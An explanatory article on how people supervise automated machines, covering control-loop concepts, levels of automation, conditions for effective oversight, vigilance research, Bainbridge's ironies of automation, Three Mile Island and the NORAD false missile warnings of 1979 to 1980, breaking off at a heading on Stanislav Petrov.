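# Human control of automated systems: how military and industrial operators came to supervise machines, and where supervision failed

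## What human control of an automated system involves

Human control of an automated system is a person's power to direct, correct or stop a machine that otherwise runs by itself. Since the 1940s, armed forces and industrial firms have increasingly used machines to detect things, regulate processes and select what to act on, while people watch, approve or intervene. Power stations, airliners, chemical plants and air-defence missiles run this way, and so do newer AI systems that propose a diagnosis or a target. The operator is whoever has the job of watching, directing or stopping such a system, or approving its actions, while it works. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers have disagreed for decades about how much control operators really have.

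A fuel tank that fills automatically illustrates the basic parts of an automated system. A float acts as the sensor, measuring the fuel level. The controller, a small computer, compares the reading with a target level and signals a motorised valve on the inlet pipe. This valve is the actuator, the part that changes something in the world. It closes when the fuel reaches the target and opens again when lorries draw fuel off. An operator sits at a display of the level in a nearby control room. An alarm sounds when the tank is 95 percent full, and a stop button closes the valve whatever the controller is doing.

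### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a computer does the continuous work and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, explains that the name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

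The workshop's report defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It moves a tank's valve, reads the new level and moves the valve again, without waiting for the operator. In the broad sense, the computer may only condense readings into a display, or turn the order "fill to 80 percent" into a timed sequence of valve movements, and it need not check the result. Sheridan and Hennessy add that operators may be unable to tell the two apart, because they see and act only through the computer. A timed sequence written for an empty tank could overflow one that is already half full, because it pours in the same quantity regardless of the level.

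The supervisor repeats five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. The tank operator works out how much fuel tomorrow's lorries will need, enters a target level, watches the filling and occasionally adjusts the target, takes over if the valve jams, and orders the delivery earlier the next week. Sheridan and Hennessy say this work is intermittent and depends more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

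Supervising an automated system involves two difficulties. A supervisor cannot follow everything in a complex system at once, so the system has to select the information needed for a decision and signal the conditions that require attention. Operators also act on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. For example, one operator might climb a tank every half hour to check a working float gauge with a dipstick, while another never checks a faulty one.

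### Five roles for a person

The operator's contribution can take five forms, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

- **Doing the task.** The operator opens and closes the valve by hand. Without the operator, no fuel flows.
- **Approving each action.** The controller proposes to open the valve and waits. Without a press of the button, the valve stays shut.
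- **Vetoing.** The controller announces that it will open the valve in sixty seconds. Without a press of the button, the valve opens.
- **Monitoring for faults.** Filling goes on unannounced while the operator looks for signs of trouble, such as a level that stays still while the pump runs. If nobody looks, filling goes on anyway.
- **Setting limits in advance.** Someone fixes a maximum level and a maximum flow before filling starts. That person can then go home, and the limits still hold.

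Approving a system's actions is substantially different from being able to veto them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval a gate and a veto a switch. A process with a gate cannot produce its result without the person, even if approval has become routine, whereas a process with a switch produces its result by default and the person can only prevent or change it. They treat limits set in advance as a separate kind of control, because the person shapes which actions the system may take without deciding on any individual action. They count such limits as control only if someone can inspect how the system behaves and revise them, since otherwise the limits are just part of the design.

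One person often holds several of these roles on the same machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for the driver to correct, though the driver may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. They see a tension in combining these roles, because a person whose approvals keep the process moving is part of it and so is badly placed to judge it from outside. Their main remedy is a second overseer, further from the process, who looks at patterns across many decisions.

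### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers classify human control of automated systems by the operator's position relative to "the loop", the circuit that runs from sensor to controller to actuator and back to the sensor through the process being controlled. A person is in the loop if the system acts only after that person approves, and on the loop if it acts unless that person stops it. A person is out of the loop if the system acts when no one can intervene in time.

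The terms are standard in the debate about weapons, but they have never quite settled who is in control. Human Rights Watch used all three in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, but counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The US Defense Department's directive instead put every human-supervised autonomous weapon in the wider class of autonomous weapon systems, whether the supervision was good or bad, according to *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard Law School clinic.

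DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the loop metaphor is appealing as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes, and that finding ourselves a place in or on the loop is reassuring. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the reassurance is mostly undeserved. They return to a drawing by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a sensor and an actuator form a circuit that extends through a person. That loop is real because information flows one way and instructions flow back the other. A system that produces one-off decisions lacks this return path. It takes in information from many places and issues a decision, but the outcome does not routinely travel back to those places.

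A program might read the laboratory results for a shipload of fuel and recommend accepting it into the tank. If the operator agrees and the fuel is contaminated, it mixes with everything in the tank and cannot be separated, even if a later reading detects the contamination. If the operator instead wrongly approves opening a valve, the level on the display soon shows the mistake, and the operator can undo most of it with the stop button.

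Wilson and colleagues also object to the phrase "in the loop" because of its meaning in ordinary English. Keeping a friend in the loop means keeping the friend informed, without expecting the friend to act. The phrase can therefore make a person who only receives information seem to be in control. The paper's title, modeled on "greenwashing", is a term for using such language to make a product look safe.

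The objection applies more to the word than to the distinction it describes. A one-off decision can still either need a person's consent or take effect without it, and Baum and Laux define their gate and switch by that difference, without referring to a circuit. But a one-off decision can't be corrected afterward, so whoever approves it has to be right the first time.

### Levels of automation

The best-known attempt to measure how much a machine does is a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The version that later researchers published in 2000 runs roughly as follows:

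| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
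| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person |

At level 4, the tank's display recommends filling to 80 percent and the operator turns the valve. At level 5, the controller turns the valve after the operator presses "approve". At level 6, the controller turns it after a sixty-second countdown unless the operator cancels. At level 7, the controller opens the valve and the display reports that it has done so. If the operator leaves the room for ten minutes, the tank stays unfilled at level 5 but starts filling at level 6. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this break between gate and switch as one more increment.

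Other critics asked which part of the work the machine was doing. The 2000 version divided the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a system can have a different level of automation at each. A tank with automatic gauges and a hand-turned valve, for example, is highly automated at the first stage but hardly at all at the last. Sheridan himself said in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

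In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to placing human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line. The line implies that more of one means less of the other, and he argues that designers believed this. He puts the two on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control, while riding a bicycle or playing the piano is the reverse. Mousetraps and land mines are low on both. He wants most designs for complex and poorly understood tasks to be high on both. One of his examples is the surgical robot, whose automation lets a surgeon cut more precisely than an unaided hand could.

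Two equally automated systems can give their operators different amounts of control. For example, two tanks might fill automatically using the same controller. The first is a sealed unit with no display. The second gives its operator far more control because it displays the level and its trend over the past hour, lets the operator change the target or slow the flow at any moment, and has a stop button.

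This is a good argument against treating automation as a loss of control by definition. It doesn't establish that designers can always combine automation with human control, and Shneiderman doesn't claim they can. Where a system must act too fast for a person to intervene, he relies on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. The second tank's panel also gives the operator controls, but the example doesn't show that an operator could use them under difficult conditions.

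### Formal and effective control

An operator who has to press "approve" before every filling may do so four hundred times a shift without looking. By the usual definition, that operator is in the loop. Baum and Laux deny that this is oversight, and think a well-prepared operator with only a veto may oversee the system better. When does a person who is formally in charge actually affect the outcome?

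Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective oversight, drawn largely from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. The person must be able to affect the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in command of his or her own actions, and intend to do the job properly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a shorter, more practical list, requiring enough information, enough time and a workable means of stopping the activity. Both lists resemble a definition of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate, that Liu and Xu (2025) give in *Human-controllable AI*: the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time to influence the system.

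For an operator at a screen, these lists amount to information, time, competence and authority. Any one of these can be inadequate even when the other three are sufficient.

An operator needs accurate information to control an automated system. Suppose the float that measures the fuel level in a tank sticks at 60 percent when the target is 80. The controller keeps the valve open, and the display still reads 60 as the fuel rises past 90. The alarm does not sound because it relies on the same float. The operator knows the plant, has an hour to act and has a working stop button, but sees no reason to press it.

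Whether an operator has enough time to intervene can be calculated. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and the alarm sounds at 95 percent, leaving room for 50 more. At a flow of 10 cubic metres a minute, the operator has five minutes before the tank overflows. If the owner fits a bigger pump that delivers 50 a minute, the operator has one minute. If the valve takes three minutes to close, the tank will then overflow even when the operator presses the button the instant the alarm sounds, although the display, training and rules have not changed. Sterz and colleagues observe that time pressure may leave an operator too few seconds to understand a warning or, in the extreme case, to act on it.

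A lack of competence is harder to notice. If the display correctly shows that the valve is shut but the level is still rising, an experienced operator might suspect a leak from a second pipe and go to close it by hand. A new operator might press stop, which does nothing because the valve is already shut, and wait for the level to settle. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their formal definition because they say it works through the other conditions, but they doubt that anyone without it is likely to be effective.

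An operator may see a problem in time and know the remedy but lack the authority to use it, as when only the shift manager can halt a delivery and the manager isn't answering the telephone. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. Real authority can also be hard to use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes organisations that keep the power to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. For example, halting a delivery to a tank that feeds a hospital's generators could leave them without fuel.

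The conditions come from analysis, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since that depends on the setting. The conditions can serve as a checklist for finding what an operator lacks, but they cannot certify that the operator has enough. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental support for the link to responsibility. People who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and felt less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a choice. These results show how overseers feel, but provide little evidence about whether a real choice would have saved the drone. Other people may not share those feelings when they assign blame. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for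 preventing harm but lacks the agency to do so.

The example so far has only one tank. Sheridan and Hennessy noted in 1984 that one supervisor and one computer may serve many low-level controllers. Much of the economic case for automation rests on this arrangement. If the same screen shows twenty tanks, each with the slower pump, and ten alarms sound together, the operator who had five minutes for one tank now has an average of thirty seconds for each, and must spend part of that time working out which alarms are real.

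## From radar watchkeeping to Three Mile Island, 1948 to 1983

The Royal Air Force first met the problem of human monitoring during the Second World War, when its aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the rare blips that revealed German submarines. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US report on tank crews, describes these observers as extensively trained and obviously motivated. They still missed more blips as a patrol wore on, and the undetected submarines went on to attack Allied ships. According to Noyes, radar operators had been working eight-hour shifts. Shifts that long make sense only if people can stay attentive for as long as they are awake and willing.

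### Mackworth's clock test

The air force asked Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, to study the problem, and he published his main results in 1948. His volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white dial, one step every second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. It skipped twelve times in twenty minutes according to Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, or twelve times per half-hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*. Either way, no more than one movement in a hundred called for a response.

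Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more gradually until the end. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes how Mackworth also varied the conditions. Volunteers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others had a telephone beside them and knew a message might come. Waiting for it made them worse at the task, but when the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. A third group had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone. Mackworth warned them to expect more signals there, but the warning had no effect.

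Telling people when a watch mattered most did not prevent their vigilance from declining, although a direct appeal did help for a while. According to Noyes, Mackworth listed shorter watches, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines as the measures that worked. Later experiments suggested that even short watches were less safe than they had seemed. The National Academies report that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15. Replacing the watcher every half-hour is therefore too late to prevent most of the decline.

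The size of the decrement depends heavily on the task. People do better listening than looking, and better when signals are strong, frequent and regular. They do worse when signals are mixed into a rapid series of harmless events, which several researchers consider the strongest influence. This is a problem for automation because a reliable machine produces the rare and irregular signals that people detect worst.

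Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether they have seen something, helped researchers ask what declines during a watch. A watcher can miss a signal because it looks no different from the background, or because the watcher demands stronger evidence before responding. The theory separates the two by comparing the hit rate *H*, the share of signals the watcher reports, with the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless events reported as signals. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from the background, is *d′ = z(H) − z(F)*, where *z* converts each rate into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve.

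Suppose a watcher begins by reporting 84 percent of signals and 16 percent of harmless events. The *z* values are about 1 and −1, so *d′* is 2. An hour later the watcher reports 69 percent of signals and 7 percent of harmless events. The *z* values are about 0.5 and −1.5, so *d′* is still 2. The watcher sees as well as before but has become more reluctant to press the button.

Many experiments have found this second pattern, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. True losses of sensitivity seem to occur mainly when signals are faint, events come fast or the task strains memory. The distinction made no difference to the result for the submarine patrol, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because encouraging a reluctant watcher to report more will also bring more false alarms.

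Experiments with several displays gave contradictory results. Jerison (1963) had people watch three displays at once, and detection declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the watchers missed many signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider (1981) offered a partial explanation. They trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and performance then held steady for the whole session. Their result suggests that practice can prevent the decline, at least for signals a trainer can specify in advance.

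### The Fitts list and the tasks left over

If people watch badly and machines don't tire, an engineer might reasonably give the watching to a machine. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, proposed a general method for such choices in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. The designer breaks a system into its essential functions, then decides whether a person or a machine should perform each one. Later writers nicknamed the result the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024, *The ironies of ‘human factors’*). Such lists typically credit people with judgement and improvisation, and machines with speed and tireless repetition.

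Lists comparing human and machine abilities usually credit people with "graceful degradation", meaning that people under strain tend to get gradually worse, whereas a machine may simply stop. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned engineers against designing machines to degrade this way. Gradual decline is hard for an operator to notice, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

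Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had a larger complaint about how designers divided the work. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them. In a chemical plant, for instance, normal running and shutdown might be automatic while start-up and emergencies stay manual. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but the operator then rarely controls the plant except when it is most difficult to control. She argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, because operators kept in practice by doing the easy parts.

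Hollnagel and Dekker trace the mistake to the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else. This holds only if the parts of a system don't affect one another. In the chemical plant they do, because automating normal running changes how well the operator can handle a start-up. The objection doesn't refute the comparisons themselves, and Mackworth's results are still a good reason to automate routine monitoring. But somebody then has to notice when the machine stops monitoring properly, and the list doesn't help design that person's job.

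### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised-water reactor. Water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply, the feedwater, boiled to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser kept the reactor's water at the right pressure with a cushion of steam above the liquid. A relief valve at the top let out excess pressure. If this valve leaked, operators could close the block valve behind it.

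At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because of trouble in the equipment that purified the water. The turbine shut down. Heat built up in the reactor circuit, the pressure rose, and within seconds the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, both correct responses. After thirteen seconds the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape through it.

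The lamp for the relief valve went out in the control room. The plant had added this lamp after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier. The operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close.

They also had another fault to deal with. Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but two valves between the pumps and the steam generators were shut, possibly since a test two days before. A maintenance tag hid one of the lamps showing that the valves were shut, and an operator didn't notice for eight minutes.

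More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor later testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, so a lit alarm did not necessarily indicate a new problem. A computer printed the alarms in sequence, which might have helped the operators reconstruct what had happened, but the printer jammed at one point and fell more than two and a half hours behind, so the printout did not show the plant's current condition.

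About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing water into the reactor. Within about three more minutes, the operators had shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to a fraction. A gauge showed the water in the pressuriser rising, and their training had taught them never to let that tank fill completely, because without its steam cushion a surge of pressure could damage the pipes. The rising level also seemed to show that the reactor had plenty of water, and no instrument directly measured the water around the core.

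The gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressuriser, but that level was a misleading guide to how much water was in the reactor. As pressure fell, water in the reactor circuit started to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser and out through the open valve. The level in the pressuriser therefore rose while the reactor emptied. The operators had a general understanding of saturation, the point at which water boils at a given pressure, but nobody had trained them specifically in its dangers to the core.

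The temperature of the pipe leading away from the relief valve was a further clue, because escaping water heated the pipe. Plant procedures required operators to close the block valve if the pipe went above 130°F. It had been well above that for weeks, and nobody had closed the valve, so a high reading looked like the usual leak. The operators shut the block valve at 6:22, more than two hours after the accident began. One of them testified both that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it and that the crew could think of nothing else to try. By then water no longer covered the top of the core, and severe damage to the fuel followed.

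The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that there had been earlier warnings. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers. One of those plants, Davis-Besse, had an incident in September 1977 that shared several features with the accident. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the company lost track of the warning. In April 1978 an engineer at another utility asked how operators would respond to a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure. The manufacturer took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to the companies running its reactors.

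The crew had the authority to close the block valve, which worked, and they had two hours to do it, more time than most emergencies allow. But they lacked accurate information about the relief valve and did not understand boiling in the reactor well enough to doubt the lamp. They also turned down automatic pumps that had been responding correctly, so the bad equipment was not solely to blame. People soon drew two opposite conclusions from the crew's decision to override the pumps.

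### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge that reuses her title, Strauch recalls that managers, designers and regulators responded to Three Mile Island by calling for operators to be removed from such plants. Charles Perrow and Jens Rasmussen, two leading analysts of industrial accidents, answered that operators' errors came from the systems in which they worked. Bainbridge made a similar argument about automation. She wrote that removing the operator leaves the designer's errors in place, and that somebody has to deal with them when they surface. More may therefore depend on the remaining operator as control systems become more advanced.

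Her first premise is that operators lose skills they don't use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level by hand, they make few adjustments and the process settles quickly. Novices overshoot and overcorrect, so the process swings around the target, because they lack the expert's fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may have lost that judgement and be a novice again by the time of an emergency. Emergencies also demand unusual actions, which require more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and the person taking over is likely to lack both.

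Diagnostic knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by doing the work manually, and that the operators' successors would never get that experience.

Even an operator in perfect practice has to know what the plant is doing now. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used the time to form predictions and plans, which takes longer than reading the dials. An operator who suddenly takes over from a machine has to act without them. For example, an alarm might leave five minutes to respond when understanding the plant takes fifteen.

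Her third premise is that the watch itself is impossible. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. This overstates his data, which show a fall of about a tenth in the first half-hour and a slower decline afterwards. Her better argument is that operators stop checking automatic equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time, which can happen even when they are wide awake. Later researchers named this habit automation complacency. Alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help either, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

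Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more precisely. The operator therefore cannot verify each decision as it happens, and can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis operators could overrule the computer if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions in the first place. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

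This holds less generally than the other three. People can often recognise a bad result even when they could not have calculated how to avoid it. An airline passenger, for example, knows when a landing was too hard. But this helps little with one-off decisions, because nobody can correct them afterwards.

Bainbridge supported her case with other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, but experiments of the period had mixed results. Wickens and Kessel, whom Strauch cites, found that people who controlled a system manually detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. Ephrath and Young (1981) also found manual control better when there was a single thing to control, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study Ephrath reported, computer advice made performance worse because operators still made the decisions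 themselves and then had to check the computer too.

She added that monitoring is bad for morale because it is dull and carries heavy responsibility, yet gives the operator no chance to acquire the skills that responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge did not want to return to manual control. She based her recommendations on how fast a process can fail and whether it can safely stop. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Where there are several minutes to work out what is happening, a person can shut the process down. Where a failure can develop within seconds, as in her example of the pressurised-water reactor, the process needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one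 and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it. For failures that are fast but not instant, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking. This requires frequent sessions in a realistic simulator. If the response involves more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should perform some of them.

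Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift to keep their skills. Where that was impossible, she recommended practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so she argued that training had to teach general strategies for solving problems. She found it odd that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence when the instructions did not cover a problem. She thought the best automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training.

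To help operators monitor the plant, she recommended alarms, if necessary with further alarms to show that the first had failed, and some analysis to direct the operator to the right part of the plant. She warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people, a problem that industrial alarm standards later addressed. She also noted that a good automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The system should therefore report when its own corrections are unusual, as well as when the results are.

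She proposed that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when a faster or more opaque method would work better. A company that buys a computer for its speed has an obvious reason to reject this proposal.

### Which ironies persist

Strauch, a retired investigator from the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's predictions with later accidents. In 1985 a Boeing 747 bound for San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines. The autopilot steered increasingly hard against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the pilots recovered it only shortly before it would have hit the sea. Investigators blamed the captain for failing to monitor his instruments. Strauch points out that he had been monitoring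 them for hours, a job Bainbridge had called impossible. The accident also fits Bainbridge's warning about automatic controllers that hide a fault by compensating for it.

More than twenty years later, the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship entered the wrong sea conditions into its automatic navigation system. The ship began to wander, and they raised a steering limit to silence the resulting alarms. Then they left the bridge to the second mate, who did not know about the settings. When the turns grew alarming, he took manual control, as operators generally learn to do, and made the swings worse until the ship heeled 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people aboard. Bainbridge had written that an operator who takes over may set the process swinging and be unable to tell whether the system or his own corrections are at fault.

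A less famous part of Bainbridge's argument is that a supervisor who never practises is no better placed to take over than the operator who calls for help. A pipeline rupture in Michigan in 2010 supports this. Controllers hundreds of miles away attributed the alarms to a harmless gap in the flow and twice restarted the pumps, sending more oil through the break. They called in supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the mistake lasted over 17 hours.

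Strauch adds the irony that automation can hide the weakness of an operator who was never good enough. He describes a captain who had twice failed flight tests and usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. In 1994, in cloud and snow near Columbus, Ohio, the autopilot held the correct path, but the captain failed to watch the airspeed, which he still controlled by hand on that aircraft. The aircraft stalled and crashed. Another irony is that designers keep adding functions faster than companies can afford to train operators to use them. The US aviation regulator found in 2013 that pilots often learned to use their automation unsupervised, on ordinary flights.

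He doubts that anyone will resolve the ironies soon. No developer can promise a system without unexpected faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding a human in reserve, and the conditions that weaken that person's performance will remain. Yet he reports that the United States had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983 and far fewer by the time he wrote, thanks partly to automatic warnings of high ground and approaching aircraft. His examples show how supervision fails, but because he chose them from accidents, they do not show how often operators caught a fault in time. The falling accident rate suggests that automation can create the problems Bainbridge described and still make flying safer overall.

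Hollnagel and Dekker think the trouble goes beyond automation. They argue that training, written procedures and equipment design all try to make people more predictable, although systems keep running largely because people depart from the plan when it doesn't fit. They cite a study of anaesthetists who had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every heart operation to make it usable, and who came to call their improvised version the "normal" screen. Three Mile Island is consistent with their argument, even though the operators there overrode a machine that was right. The crew turned down the pumps because they were following what they had been taught about a full pressuriser, in a situation their teachers had not imagined.

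## False warnings and mistaken shootdowns in military systems, 1979 to 2024

In 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island turned down automatic pumps that were responding correctly. Later that year, American officers watching for nuclear attack correctly rejected a computer warning of hundreds of incoming missiles, and a Soviet officer correctly rejected another false warning in 1983. But in 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that their radar was tracking accurately, and in 2003 Patriot missile batteries killed three airmen on their own side. The military operators differed in how much time they had, whether they had a second source of evidence, and what they had the authority to do.

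### The NORAD warnings

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, gathered data from satellites and radars and passed its analysis to three other command posts. These were the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and the post of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how warnings could be checked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, while radars tracked the missile as an object, so a real attack should have shown up in two physically different ways. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so the other three could compare NORAD's analysis with the original data.

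The posts routinely dealt with odd readings. In 1979 they held 1,544 conferences on harmless readings or changes to the sensors, and 78 more on detections that might have threatened North America. Because real attacks are rare, almost every alert would be false. Only four incidents in 1979 and the first half of 1980 reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. None reached the third level, which includes the president.

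On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast picked up a falling rocket body. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo written the same day, recorded that the radar had reported a submarine-launched missile with high confidence and predicted it would land off Oregon. Procedure technically required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a more urgent conference. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed.

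On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display, and engineers could not reproduce the failure.

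NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded with a covering note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. The conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off anyway, though the president was not aboard.

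A hardware fault caused the false warning of 3 June 1980. At 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, adds that the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 of these missiles, all listed as having already landed.

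NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff never saw the false numbers they were sending.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference required an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack.

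Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missile warnings reappeared. A software change meant to catch them failed, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

In the best-known story from these months, a military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm did begin at about that hour. On either date, the White House received the warning before it learned of the officers' doubts.

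The officers had only minutes, but they had sensors that did not depend on the faulty equipment. It also helped that their authority was limited. SAC could start engines on ambiguous evidence because it could shut them off again, but an attack required orders from much higher up. Brown concluded that the human safeguards had worked well, although the June incidents further weakened his confidence in the computers.

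Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause someone to ignore a real one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that officials blamed a 46-cent chip for failures of organisation and design, and that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, also blamed poor management and inadequate computers.

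Some of the fixes gave operators better evidence. NORAD added a display of what it was transmitting and stopped testing its lines with messages that looked like attack warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting crews.

### Stanislav Petrov

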